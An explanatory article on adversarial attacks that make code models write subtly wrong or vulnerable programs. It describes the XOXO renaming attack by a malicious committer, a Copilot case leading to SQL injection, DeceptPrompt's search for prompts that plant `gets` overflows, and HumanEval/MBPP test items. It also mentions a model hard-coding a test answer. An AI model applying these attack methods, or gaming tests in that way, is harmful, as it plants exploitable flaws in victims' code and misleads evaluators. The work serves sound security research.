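# How adversarial inputs make code models write programs that pass some unit tests and fail others

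## What is a partly wrong program, and how could an outsider cause one?

A code model is a large language model that programmers use to write or complete programs. Its prompt is all the text it receives for one request, and it continues that text with code. An adversarial attack on a code model is a deliberate edit to the prompt, or to material that will later be included in the prompt, intended to make the code worse. The resulting program may still work on most inputs and fail on only a few, which makes the fault easy to overlook.

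Researchers have studied such edits since about 2019, first on models that label existing code and later on models that write code. In *XOXO*, Štorek, Gupta and colleagues (2026) attacked eight code-writing models by renaming variables and functions in the code that a coding assistant, the tool inside a programmer's editor, would pass to the model.

### A function that differentiates polynomials

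One of the eight was Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, an October 2024 model that Anthropic has long since superseded. The task in question asks for a Python function named `derivative`. Its input is a list of a polynomial's coefficients, constant first, so `[3, 1, 2, 4, 5]` stands for 3 + x + 2x² + 4x³ + 5x⁴. The function should return the derivative in the same form, here 1 + 4x + 12x² + 20x³, or `[1, 4, 12, 20]`. Under attack, the model wrote this (without the docstring, the plain-language description that sits under a function's name):

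```python
def derivative(xs: list):
    if len(xs) <= 1:      # the faulty check
        return [0]
    result = []
    for i in range(1, len(xs)):
        result.append(xs[i] * i)
    return result
```

The loop correctly skips the constant, multiplies every other coefficient by its power and collects the products. The fault is in the `if` above it, which makes the function return `[0]` for a one-element list such as `[1]`. The reference solution (the benchmark's own program, whose outputs count as correct) returns an empty list, `[]`. Štorek and colleagues say the fault appears only on single-element lists, but the code also returns `[0]` for an empty list, where the reference returns `[]`. The check is unnecessary, because without it the loop would run zero times on an empty or single-element list and the function would return `[]`. *Intention Chain-of-Thought Prompting with Dynamic Routing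 for Code Generation* (2025) includes a correct solution to the same task that has a special case only for the empty list and lets the loop handle a lone constant.

A unit test runs a function on one input and compares the result with the expected one. By the usual convention, which *ReCatcher* (2025) also adopts, a program counts as logically correct if it passes every test for its task. The derivative task comes from HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written problems that *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced, and a copy of the set on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, has five tests for it. Running the faulty function through them by hand gives:

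| Input | Expected | Faulty function returns |
|---|---|---|
| `[3, 1, 2, 4, 5]` | `[1, 4, 12, 20]` | `[1, 4, 12, 20]` |
| `[1, 2, 3]` | `[2, 6]` | `[2, 6]` |
| `[3, 2, 1]` | `[2, 2]` | `[2, 2]` |
| `[3, 2, 1, 0, 4]` | `[2, 2, 0, 16]` | `[2, 2, 0, 16]` |
| `[1]` | `[]` | `[0]` |

So it passes four tests out of five. (The attack study used HumanEval+, which runs the same tasks on many more inputs.)

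It is debatable whether `[0]` is a bug. The derivative of a constant is zero, and `[0]` is a sensible way to write zero as a list of coefficients. The docstring has no example with a single coefficient, so it leaves the case open. *Evaluating LLMs' Mathematical and Coding Competency through Ontology-guided Interventions* (2024) prints a solution to this task that returns `[0]` for one coefficient. Programmers also disagree on Rosetta Code's *Polynomial derivative* page, which collects versions of one program in many languages. The F# and Factor versions give an empty list for a constant, while the FreeBASIC version gives 0. "Wrong" here means "disagrees with the reference solution", so this is a weaker example of a dangerous bug than it first looks.

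The function is still a good example of a partly wrong program. Code elsewhere in a project that expects an empty list could break on `[0]`, but only when someone differentiated a constant. The attack also changed the result, because Štorek and colleagues attacked only tasks that a model had already solved. With the original names in its prompt, the same model had written a function that agreed with the reference on every test.

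### What the model reads, and how it picks the next word

The researchers added three other solved problems from the same benchmark to the prompt for the derivative task, presented them as functions from the same project, and asked the model to follow their naming and style and to reuse them if possible. This extra material is the context, which is the surrounding code and text that a coding assistant puts into the prompt besides the request itself. The attacker edits this context. In the successful attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 with HumanEval+ tasks, the researchers changed exactly one name per attack, in about three places in the code on average.

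It may seem odd that one name in a neighbouring function could alter a boundary check in a new one. A language model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and before each token it computes a score $z_i$ for every token that could come next. The scores depend on everything in the prompt and everything written so far. A setting known as temperature, $T$, governs how the scores become probabilities:

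$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A high temperature $T$ flattens the probabilities, which makes unlikely tokens more likely to be chosen. As $T$ approaches zero, nearly all the probability goes to the token with the highest score. Always choosing that token is called greedy decoding. A new name in the context shifts all the scores a little. The top token usually stays the same, but if two continuations had close scores, a small shift can reverse their order, and the rest of the program then has to follow from the new choice. For example, once the model has written `if len(xs) <= 1:`, it has to return something on the next line.

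Štorek and colleagues ran their main experiments at temperature 0 (greedy decoding). The same prompt then gives the same program, so a change in the program can be attributed to the change in the prompt rather than to random sampling. Claude's output may still vary slightly, since Anthropic warns that temperature 0 does not make its models fully deterministic. Repeatable output also helps an attacker, because a renaming that spoils the program on the attacker's machine should spoil it on the victim's too.

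### Passing all tests, some, or none

A partly wrong program passes at least one unit test for its task and fails at least one. A program that passes none, including one too broken to run, is a total failure. Štorek and colleagues count an attack as successful if the program fails even one test, so their headline success rates combine partly wrong programs with total failures.

Code models produce partly wrong programs even without an attacker. *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors* (2024) sorted the failed HumanEval programs of several models by whether they failed all their tests or only some. Partial failures were more likely to involve a wrong condition or several missing steps, and 82% of the tasks with a faulty `if` were partial failures. The derivative function, with its one bad `if`, is a typical example. Programs with missing steps also often pass some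 tests. In one case, CodeGen-16B was supposed to write a program that processed a string in several steps, but it wrote only the first, which split the string at its spaces. The program still passed the tests whose input contained spaces.

Some programs pass tests by luck. In the HumanEval task `below_threshold`, a function must check whether all numbers in a list are below a limit. Four of the six tests expect the answer `True`, so a useless function that ignores its input and always returns `True` passes two thirds of them. Both this function and the derivative function count as "partly wrong", so the share of tests a program passes matters more than whether it passes any.

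Even a program in the top category may still be wrong, because testing can show that a program is incorrect but cannot prove it correct, as *Helping LLMs Improve Code Generation Using Feedback from Testing and Static Analysis* (2024) notes. Without the fifth test in the table above, the faulty `derivative` would count as correct.

### Bugs and vulnerabilities

A functional bug gives the wrong result on some input that the function ought to handle. A vulnerability is a fault that an attacker can exploit, and a program can have one even if it passes all the functional tests. Štorek and colleagues measured vulnerabilities separately, on CWEval, a benchmark with functional and security tests for each task. They counted a vulnerability only if the program passed every functional test and failed at least one security test.

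In one case, GPT 4.1 had to write a function that checks whether a web address lies within a given domain, so that a site can safely redirect a visitor there. With the original context, the model wrote a check that accepted `example.com` itself and anything ending in `.example.com`. The researchers then renamed one parameter, from `results` to `adapter_mode`, in an unrelated context function that writes text to a temporary file, and the model left out the dot before `example.com`. The new function still accepts `music.example.com` and rejects `another.com`, as the docstring requires, but it also accepts `attackerswebsiteexample.com`, a name that anyone could register.

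That program passes all its functional tests. The line between the two kinds of fault depends on which inputs the tester thought of. If someone had included the hostile address in the ordinary unit tests, the redirect function would count as partly wrong.

### Adversarial inputs and edits that change nothing

The idea of an adversarial input comes from work on neural networks in general. *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* (2020) defines adversarial examples as small input perturbations that result in incorrect predictions, and mentions that they raise safety concerns in computer vision for autonomous vehicles. A perturbation to a picture can be too faint for a person to see, but every changed character in code is visible. An attacker who wants to go unnoticed therefore needs an edit that readers have no reason to question.

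A semantics-preserving change fits that description. It alters the text of the code and leaves what the code does unchanged. Here is a three-line function:

```python
def total(price, tax):
    amount = price + tax
    return amount
```

And here it is after a renaming:

```python
def total(price, tax):
    ledger = price + tax
    return ledger
```

Both versions return the same sum for every pair of numbers, so they pass the same tests, but to a code model they are different texts. In *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (2019), Yefet, Alon and Yahav explained why renaming variables suits an attacker. A variable usually appears in several places, so one renaming changes the model's input at several points. The code still compiles, and some variables matter so little to readability that nobody notices a new name.

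An adversarial input is one that somebody picked because it makes the model's output worse. Renaming is not adversarial in itself. Programmers rename things every day, and presumably one of them occasionally causes an assistant to make a mistake without knowing it. The XOXO attack differs from prompt injection because its input contains no instruction to the model. In prompt injection, the attacker plants explicit commands in the text, and a reader who comes across them can tell that something is wrong.

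### Who the attacker is

Štorek and colleagues assume a malicious contributor with commit privileges, the right to add changes to a project's shared code. This attacker belongs to the project and is an outsider only in the sense that they work outside the victim's editor, never alter the victim's request, and may never communicate with the victim. The researchers consider this scenario realistic, citing recent supply-chain incidents, including the XZ Utils backdoor, and growing concern about insiders.

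The contributor's code reaches the victim's prompt because coding assistants automatically gather code for context. Štorek and colleagues surveyed seven assistants. All seven did this, and none let developers view, limit or log the code it gathered.

| Assistant | Same file | Other files | Other projects | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | yes | yes | yes | 0.1 (chat), 0.0 (completion) |
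| Cody | yes | yes | yes | 0.2 |
| Codeium | yes | yes | no | unknown |
| Continue | yes | no | no | 0.01 |
| Cursor | yes | yes | no | unknown |
| Replit | yes | yes | no | unknown |
| Tabnine | yes | yes | no | unknown |

The assistants joined the snippets and the instructions into one string without marking who had written each part, so a stranger's code was presented in the same way as a colleague's or the victim's own. Some of the tools let developers add files or folders to the context by hand, but those controls could not exclude a file that the assistant had chosen itself. These products change quickly, and the table describes them as they were when the researchers examined them. Where the temperature is known, it is close to zero, so an attacker could expect the victim's assistant to behave much as it had when the attacker tested the attack.

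The attacker must work out which parts of the project the assistant will pull in for a given task, and guess what the victim is going to build, perhaps from an issue tracker or a feature request. They must also know which assistant and model the victim uses. Štorek and colleagues think this is often feasible, because organisations tend to settle on a few licensed tools. The attacker then sets up the same tools, tries renamings until one spoils the output, and gets that renaming merged. The victim receives it through version control, the system that keeps everyone's copy of the project in sync. The attacker doesn't need the model's internal parameters, but the search takes many calls to the model, from a few dozen to several thousand per attack on average.

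An attacker with commit privileges could commit a bug directly, but the bug would carry their name, and a reviewer might catch it. With the renaming, the attacker's commit contains nothing faulty, and the faulty lines appear later in the victim's work.

The researchers tried the whole sequence once on a real product, GitHub Copilot, in a small web application. Copilot wrote a safe database query when a shared variable was named `USE_RAW_QUERIES`. When the researchers renamed the variable `RAW_QUERIES`, Copilot instead pasted the user's search text straight into the query. This allows SQL injection, an attack in which a visitor types text that the database runs as a command. The effect persisted across multiple sessions, and also when the researchers moved the variable to another file and imported it. They reported the problem to GitHub, which fixed that particular case before the paper came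 out.

Two of the requirements are harder to meet than they sound. The attacker has to reproduce the victim's context closely, and Štorek and colleagues concede that a renaming that works in one context may not work in another. In their benchmark experiments, they ran the search on the exact prompt under attack, which a real attacker would rarely have in full. The attacker also has to recognise when the attack has succeeded. Benchmarks include tests that detect wrong programs, but outside a benchmark the victim has not written the function yet, so the attacker would first have to write tests for it.

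## How do HumanEval+ and MBPP+ decide that a program is wrong?

HumanEval+ and MBPP+ run a program on many inputs, usually a hundred or more per task, and compare each result with the reference solution's. They count the program as wrong if any result differs. The two benchmarks add tests to HumanEval and MBPP, which had so few that many wrong programs passed.

### The original benchmarks

OpenAI published HumanEval in 2021. Each of its 164 tasks gives the model a function's name, its parameters and a docstring, and the model writes the rest. OpenAI's researchers wrote the tasks by hand because they had trained their models on a large part of GitHub, which already contained solutions to many existing exercises. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* mentions more than ten public repositories with solutions to problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site.

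OpenAI's researchers also judged programs by running them. Earlier work had mostly compared the text of a generated program with that of a reference solution, but two programs can look very different and do the same thing. When the researchers tried such a text score on their own models' output, wrong programs often scored higher than correct ones. They gave no partial credit, so a program that fails one test scores the same as one that crashes on all of them. An older benchmark had reported the share of tests each program passed, and they deliberately left that measure out.

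MBPP, short for Mostly Basic Programming Problems, came from Google in the same year. Crowdworkers with basic knowledge of Python wrote its 974 tasks, according to *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021). Each task has a description, usually one sentence long, a reference solution and three tests. The prompt includes all three tests, so a model can write a program that fits only those tests. One task was to write a function that recognises Woodall numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 7, 23, 63. The only Woodall number in the tests was 383, and the model wrote a function that returned `True` for 383 and `False` for everything else. Austin and colleagues found that such cheating was rare.

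The tests more often passed honest mistakes. Another MBPP task asks for a function that removes the first and last occurrence of a character from a string. No test string contained the character more than twice, and every solution from the researchers' best model deleted all occurrences. To see how common this was, the researchers wrote harder tests for 50 tasks. The model had solved 33 of them by the normal tests but only 29 by the harder ones, so roughly 12% of its apparent solutions were wrong.

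### From tests to a score

A model that samples at random can write many different programs for one task. The usual score, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of $k$ programs passes every test. Researchers generate $n$ programs per task, count the number $c$ that pass, and average this quantity over all tasks:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ programs drawn without replacement from the $n$ all fail. If a model writes five programs for a task and two are correct, three of the ten possible pairs contain no correct program, so pass@2 for this task is 0.7. The more obvious formula, $1-(1-c/n)^k$, gives 0.64, but OpenAI's researchers showed that it is biased.

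For $k=1$ the formula reduces to $c/n$. With greedy decoding, the model writes one program per task, so pass@1 is the share of tasks whose program passes every test. On a benchmark of 164 tasks, one task changes the score by about 0.6 percentage points.

### A wrong program that passed

In 2023, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, asked how many of the "correct" programs on HumanEval were really correct. Their main example is a function that ChatGPT wrote for a task called `common`, which asks for the elements that two lists share, sorted and without duplicates. With other variable names and a shorter notation, the function is:

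```python
def common(first, second):
    shared = list(set(first) & set(second))
    shared.sort()
    return list(set(shared))      # the faulty step
```

The first line of the body finds the elements that both lists contain, and the second sorts them. The last line turns the sorted list into a set and back, which can undo the sorting because a Python set has no order. Like the extra check in `derivative`, this step is unnecessary, because the duplicates were already gone.

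| Input | Expected | `common` returns |
|---|---|---|
| `[4, 3, 2, 8], []` | `[]` | `[]` |
| `[5, 3, 2, 8], [3, 2]` | `[2, 3]` | `[2, 3]` |
| `[4, 3, 2, 8], [3, 2, 4]` | `[2, 3, 4]` | `[2, 3, 4]` |
| `[6, 8, 1], [6, 8, 1]` | `[1, 6, 8]` | `[8, 1, 6]` |

The first three inputs come from HumanEval and the last from HumanEval+. The function passes the first three by luck. The standard version of Python stores a small set in a table with eight slots and puts each whole number in the slot that matches its remainder after division by eight. Any set of whole numbers from 0 to 7 therefore comes out sorted, and the common elements in the three HumanEval tests are all in that range. In the HumanEval+ test, 8 goes into slot 0 and comes out ahead of 1 and 6.

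### How EvalPlus makes new tests

Liu and colleagues built a system called EvalPlus to find inputs like the last one automatically. It first prompts ChatGPT with the reference solution, a few existing inputs and an instruction, for example a request for corner cases. Three such prompts give about 30 new inputs per task, which serve as seeds. A language model is useful because some tasks accept only inputs with a particular meaning, such as palindromes, which a random generator would hardly ever produce. But calling ChatGPT thousands of times would be slow and expensive, so EvalPlus makes the rest of the inputs by mutating the seeds.

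Mutation means changing a valid input slightly to get another. EvalPlus looks at the type of each value and applies a rule for that type. It raises or lowers a number by one. It removes, repeats or alters a piece of a string. In a list it can remove or repeat an item, or insert or replace one with a mutated version, and it does the same with lists inside lists. It also collects values that it has already seen and reuses them elsewhere. Every valid new input joins the pool and can be mutated again. A possible chain for `common` looks like this:

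```text
[5, 3, 2, 8], [3, 2]          the seed
[5, 3, 2, 9], [3, 2]          8 becomes 9
[5, 3, 2, 9], [3, 2, 2]       the 2 appears again
[5, 3, 2, 9], [3, 2, 2, 9]    the 9 from the first list goes into the second
```

The correct answer for the last input is `[2, 3, 9]`. ChatGPT's function returns `[9, 2, 3]`, because 9 leaves a remainder of 1 and goes into the slot before 2.

Blind mutation also produces inputs that the task was never meant to cover, such as a negative number for a function that only makes sense for positive ones. The reference solution's behavior on such inputs is accidental, so it would be unfair to fail a program for behaving differently. Liu and colleagues therefore wrote input contracts for 83 of the 164 tasks. A contract is a line of code such as `assert n > 0`, and EvalPlus discards any input that violates it. Contracts are easy to get slightly wrong, and the project's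 release notes, in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of evalplus*, list later repairs to the contracts of more than a dozen tasks.

The expected output for each remaining input comes from running the reference solution. The program under test has to return exactly the same value, although decimal numbers can normally differ by up to one millionth. A program that runs too slowly also counts as wrong. In the 2023 study, the time limit for each test was four times the reference solution's running time or 200 milliseconds, whichever was longer, and the project later raised the minimum to one second. Liu and colleagues' conference slides give the example of Fibonacci-like tasks, where some models wrote a simple but slow recursive function that recomputes the same values over and over.

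According to EvalPlus's documentation, testing stops by default as soon as a program fails one test, which is enough to compute pass@1. To find out how many tests a program failed, a researcher has to turn on a setting that runs them all.

### What the extra tests caught

HumanEval+ has an average of 764.1 tests per task. Liu and colleagues count an average of 9.6 in the original HumanEval, while OpenAI reports 7.7. Four tasks with over a hundred random checks each raise the 9.6 average, which falls to 7.3 without those checks.

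With greedy decoding, GPT-4's pass@1 fell from 88.4% on the old tests to 76.2% on the new ones. In whole tasks that is a drop from 145 to 125, so 20 of the programs that had counted as correct were wrong. The scores of almost all the 26 models in the study fell, but by different amounts, and this changed the ranking:

| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% |
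| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2% | 64.6% |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3% | 67.1% |

Phind-CodeLlama, an openly available model, looked slightly worse than ChatGPT on the old tests and was clearly better on the new ones.

Running hundreds of tests for every program takes time, so Liu and colleagues also made a reduced suite, HumanEval+ Mini, with 16.1 tests per task. They kept a test only if it contributed something that the others did not, and they tried three ways of measuring a contribution. Branch coverage asks which paths through the code a test runs. Mutant killing asks which artificial bugs it detects, where each bug is a small change to the reference solution, such as `<` in place of `<=`. Sample killing asks which wrong programs from real models it catches. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers left out the wrong programs of the model they were grading. For GPT-4 the results were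 as follows, with the last column worked out from the scores:

| Tests kept | Tests per task | GPT-4 pass@1 | Extra wrong programs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original HumanEval | 9.6 | 88.4% | – |
| For branch coverage | 11.3 | 86.0% | 4 |
| For mutant killing | 11.4 | 82.9% | 9 |
| For sample killing | 13.8 | 78.7% | 16 |
| For all three (Mini) | 16.1 | 78.0% | 17 |
| Full HumanEval+ | 764.1 | 76.2% | 20 |

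Coverage was a poor guide to which tests to keep. In `common`, for example, the faulty function has no branches, so any one test runs every line. Other models' mistakes were a much better guide, presumably because models tend to make the same ones. The reduced suite still missed three of GPT-4's 20 wrong programs and three of ChatGPT's, but none or one for most of the weaker models. An attack might well produce unusual mistakes too, which is a reason to measure attacks with the full suite.

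### MBPP+ and its shrinking list of tasks

The 2023 paper covers only HumanEval and leaves MBPP for future work. The main account of MBPP+ is in the release notes. The EvalPlus team started from the roughly 427 MBPP tasks that Google's researchers had checked by hand and removed those that were still badly formed, which left 399. They also repaired faulty reference solutions and raised the average number of tests per task from 3.1 to 108.5.

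In April 2024, EvalPlus's maintainers removed another 21 tasks from MBPP+, leaving 378, because the tests inherited from MBPP were wrong. They also repaired some reference solutions and told users to expect the same models' pass@1 to rise by about four percentage points, because errors in the benchmark had been making about that share of programs fail. The 378-task version was current when Štorek and colleagues ran their attacks, and *Improving LLM Code Generation via Requirement-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses it and reports an average of 104 added tests per task. EvalPlus's leaderboard page uses the new version but still describes it as having 399 tasks.

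The clean-up was probably incomplete. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) lists 57 more MBPP+ tasks that its researchers excluded. In 28 of them, every program that passed the original tests failed the new ones, regardless of which model wrote it. This suggests that the reference solutions were faulty. In the other 29, some programs passed the new tests but failed the original ones. Excluding these tasks made little difference to the study's results.

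### When the reference solution is wrong

HumanEval had the same problem. Liu and colleagues rewrote all 164 reference solutions, compared them with the originals, and found 18 of the originals faulty. Ten had wrong logic, five mishandled edge cases such as an empty list, and three were too slow. The worst example is a function that checks whether a date is valid. Its check for months with 30 days works like this:

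```python
has_30_days = month in [4, 6, 9, 11]
if has_30_days and day < 1 or day > 30:
    return False
```

Python evaluates `and` before `or`, so the condition is true in any month when `day` is greater than 30, and the function rejects 31 December. No date in the original tests exposed this error. If EvalPlus had kept the old solution and added that date, every correct program would have failed. The new solutions have also needed repairs. The release notes mention fixes for two HumanEval+ tasks, and EvalPlus's changelog lists three more for MBPP+ in June 2024.

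Vague descriptions are harder to repair, because no single answer is right. One MBPP task is to write a function "to count the number of squares in a rectangle", which could mean several things. The disagreement over `[0]` and `[]` in the derivative task also comes from a vague description. Austin and colleagues edited many of the MBPP descriptions and tests, then compared the two versions on 100 tasks. Their largest model solved 63% of the original tasks and 79% of the edited ones. *MHPP* (2024) traced 18.82% of the errors that strong models such as GPT-4 made on MBPP to the quality of the tests.

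### Short functions that models may have seen

The tasks are also easy and small. The median reference solution in MBPP is five lines long, and OpenAI compared some of HumanEval's tasks to simple programming interview questions. Each function stands alone, whereas a function in a real project usually calls code in other files. Štorek and colleagues had to add other functions to the prompt to provide any context.

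Models have probably seen many of the tasks in training. HumanEval's tasks were written by hand, but that protected them only until 2021, when they were published on GitHub with their solutions. MBPP was less protected from the start, because its crowdworkers were allowed to consult the internet. Austin and colleagues found little overlap between MBPP's reference solutions and their own models' training data. Only 32 of the 974 solutions had more than half their lines in any one document. *MHPP* reports that many MBPP tasks appear on public websites and that a leak-detection tool flagged 65.4% of the test set. That figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier one, since Austin and colleagues matched lines of code against a single training set from 2021. *One-to-many testing for code generation from (just) natural language* (Uniyal, Singh and colleagues, 2024) also lists the presence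 of MBPP's exact phrasing in training datasets as a problem. EvalPlus doesn't check whether models were trained on the tasks and leaves that to the companies that submit the models.

### Scores in 2026

In spring 2026 the best scores on Wizwand, a site that tracks benchmark results, were 95.12% on HumanEval+ and 97.88% on MBPP+, each eight tasks short of a perfect score. The MBPP+ figure is a little suspicious. If the 28 tasks with suspected faulty references had been impossible for a correct program to pass, a model that wrote only correct programs could not have scored above about 93%. Perhaps later repairs fixed those tasks, or newer models solved what older ones could not, but it's also possible that some models have learned the answers the benchmark expects.

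There is little room left for ranking. On the original HumanEval, CodeSOTA, another tracking site, put OpenAI's small model o4-mini at 97.3% and the newer, larger GPT-5 at 95.1%. The gap is less than four tasks. For a model that solves about 95% of 164 tasks, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{164}} \approx 0.017,$$

or 1.7 percentage points, so a different set of 164 similar tasks could easily have reversed the order.

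Newer benchmarks for other kinds of work leave models more room to improve. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks, such as processing a refund or changing a booking. Claude Opus 5 came first with a pass@1 of 66.50%, but succeeded on all 20 attempts for only 47.53% of the tasks.

### Why attack studies still use them

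A high starting score helps when measuring attacks, because an attack can only spoil a task that the model already solves. A model that solves 95% of the tasks gives researchers more tasks to attack than one that solves half, and when it fails under attack, the task was clearly not too hard for it. Studies of other prompt changes also use these benchmarks. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses greedy pass@1 on HumanEval+ to measure the effect of adding format rules, personas and urgency to prompts, and *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026) tests models on altered versions of HumanEval and MBPP.

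Some of the benchmarks' errors matter less when comparing a model's results before and after an attack. If a reference solution is so wrong that no sensible program can match it, the model fails before the attack, and the comparison excludes the task. Vague descriptions are still a problem. A renaming can make a model switch from one sensible reading to another, as in the derivative task, and the benchmark counts the change as a new bug.

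Contamination could make the attack look weaker or stronger than it would on new code, and it is hard to say which. A model that has memorised a solution may keep writing it whatever the neighbouring functions are called. But its recall may also depend on the exact wording of the prompt, so that a small change stops it from reproducing the solution.

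## Which changes to a prompt make a model write wrong code?

Researchers have made models write worse code by changing the wording of the request, the names in it, the comments around it, and code elsewhere in the project. In some of these studies, the goal is a program that behaves wrongly, and in others it is one that works but has a vulnerability. An attacker who wants a vulnerability also wants the functional tests to pass, because a failing test would draw attention to the code. Only the attacks that aim for wrong behaviour are designed to produce partly wrong programs.

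| What changes | What the attacker needs | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Wording or names in the request | A way to edit the request | Wrong behaviour |
| Misleading lines after the request | A way to add text, and a language model to write it | Wrong behaviour |
| Harmless-sounding prose around the request | A way to add text, and the model's token probabilities | Working code with a vulnerability |
| An open instruction to include a flaw | A way to add text | Working code with a vulnerability |
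| A short comment above the programmer's cursor | A hostile plug-in in the victim's editor, and many queries | Working code with a vulnerability |
| Names in surrounding code | Commit rights to the project, and many queries | Either |

The studies date from 2022 to 2026, but nearly all the models they tested are much weaker than today's best.

### Rewording the request

In *ReCode* (2022), Wang, Li and colleagues collected more than 30 small changes that programmers might make. Ten of them alter the docstring, for example by adding typos, changing the tense, substituting synonyms, or translating the text into German and back. Others alter the function's name, for example from `find_char_long` to `findCharLong`. The researchers also gave models the first half of a solution to complete, and changed that code by renaming a variable, turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop or adding blank lines.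 They applied these changes at random, without feedback from the model, so they measured how fragile models are in ordinary use.

One MBPP task asks for a function that checks whether all the numbers in a list are different. InCoder-6B, an early code model, solved it. After a round trip through another language, the docstring asked for a function "to see if all numbers differ from each other", and the same model wrote this line:

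```python
return len(set(data)) != len(data)
```

Turning a list into a set removes its duplicates, so the two lengths are equal exactly when all the numbers differ. The line needs `==`. With `!=`, the function is only one symbol away from a correct solution, but it gives the wrong answer for every list, including the three examples in its docstring. In another case, the researchers changed the name `remove_lowercase` to `removeLowercase`, and CodeGen-16B wrote a function that converts the whole string to lower case. This function also gets all three of its docstring's examples wrong.

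CodeGen-16B was the strongest model in the study. The table gives the share of tasks it solved with the original prompt and the share it still solved under every altered version:

| Change | HumanEval, original | HumanEval, altered | MBPP, original | MBPP, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 30.5% | 12.8% | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| Function name | 30.5% | 21.3% | 40.7% | 27.9% |
| Syntax of half-written code | 54.9% | 15.9% | 57.1% | 3.8% |
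| Layout of half-written code | 54.9% | 35.4% | 57.1% | 40.3% |

This scoring is harsh because the researchers made five random versions of each change, so a model could face 50 altered docstrings for one task and lose credit for the task by failing on any of them. A programmer who rewords a request once would see a much smaller drop than the table shows, while an attacker who can try many rewordings and keep the most damaging one would see a drop closer to it.

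Some of the changes also distort the prompt's meaning. In one printed example, a synonym tool turned "string" into "chain" and "are" into "equal", which would confuse a human programmer too. But when five annotators compared altered prompts with the originals, a majority judged the meaning to be exactly the same for 90% of the pairs.

Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code*, extended the test to Llama 3 and CodeLlama. Changing single words did the most harm and changing whole sentences did the least, presumably because a paraphrased sentence usually keeps its meaning, while a badly chosen synonym may change it. In some tests, Llama 3, a general-purpose model, was more robust than CodeLlama, which is specialised for code.

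Rewording can also undo security training. Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, tested three methods meant to make models write secure code. They left the tasks and tests unchanged and had GPT-4o rewrite the comments, for instance as informal questions from a beginner. Under these attacks, only 3 to 17% of the programs were both secure and working. The figure is low partly because 37 to 60% of the outputs that counted as secure did not work. One of the rewrites also reversed the advice in a comment, from "validate inputs" to "disable input validation", so a model that left out the validation was following the comment.

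### Adding text to the request

Instead of editing the request, an attacker can put something after it. Hossen and Hei (2025), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models for Code*, had GPT-4 write one to three misleading lines for each HumanEval and MBPP task. These could be an unused variable, a pointless condition or a comment that recommends the wrong approach. The method, called DegradePrompter, needs no access to the model under attack, because GPT-4 writes the lines from the task alone. These are some of the pass@1 scores with and without the added lines:

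| Model | HumanEval | With added lines | MBPP | With added lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 90.2% | 87.0% | 74.9% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 82.3% | 62.6% | 78.7% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 74.8% | 56.2% | 79.2% | 64.7% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 75.7% | 66.1% | 78.3% | 67.8% |
| WizardCoder 15B | 55.3% | 36.3% | 61.6% | 46.4% |

GPT-4o lost little on HumanEval and much more on MBPP, perhaps because MBPP's one-sentence descriptions leave more for a misleading comment to fill in.

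Hossen and Hei also wrote a short list of general-purpose distractions, such as the comment "Two pointers approach!" followed by two variables, and attached one at random to each task. With these, Claude 3 Sonnet's score on HumanEval rose slightly, to 82.9%. OctoCoder, a weaker open model, fell from 38.0% to 17.8%, below the 25.8% it scored with GPT-4's tailored lines. It seems that almost any stray text could make the weakest models write wrong code, while the stronger ones failed mainly when the text fitted the task.

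It is hard to say how many of these failures were mistakes, because a model may reasonably treat a comment under the request that recommends a particular approach as part of the request. Like *ReCode*, the study reports only whether programs passed all their tests, so neither shows how many of the failing programs passed some of them.

Wu, Liu and Xiao (2023), in *DeceptPrompt*, tried to make models write working code with a particular vulnerability. They put about ten sentences unrelated to security before the request, such as background on the C language or a story about a grandmother who wants to learn the method, and searched for a wording that produced the flaw. To create a target for the search, they took a safe program that a model had written and inserted the flaw by hand. They scored each wording by how probable it made the flawed part of the target and, separately, the rest of the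 program, so that the search would keep the program working. Over 150 rounds, they exchanged sentences between good wordings, swapped in synonyms and had ChatGPT paraphrase the results. The search requires the model's token probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

In one case, CodeLlama-7B wrote code that read a line of input with `fgets`, a C function that takes a maximum length. With the optimised text in front of the same request, the model used `gets`, an old function with no limit. The new program works on short lines, but a long line overwrites other memory, which an attacker may be able to exploit.

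Wu and colleagues tried the attack on 40 tasks. CodeLlama-7B produced the chosen flaw in none of them before the attack and in 25 afterwards. The other three models produced it in four to nine tasks before and 16 to 20 afterwards. The set-up makes the attack look somewhat more effective than it is. The researchers kept only tasks for which CodeLlama's normal answer was safe, so its starting score had to be about zero. They also asked each model five times per task and apparently counted a single flawed answer as a success. One of the C programs they present as working would not compile, because its `if` conditions end in Python-style colons.

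The attack could remove a check or replace a safe call with an unsafe one, but it failed in the two reported cases where the flaw required adding a step or changing the order of steps in the request.

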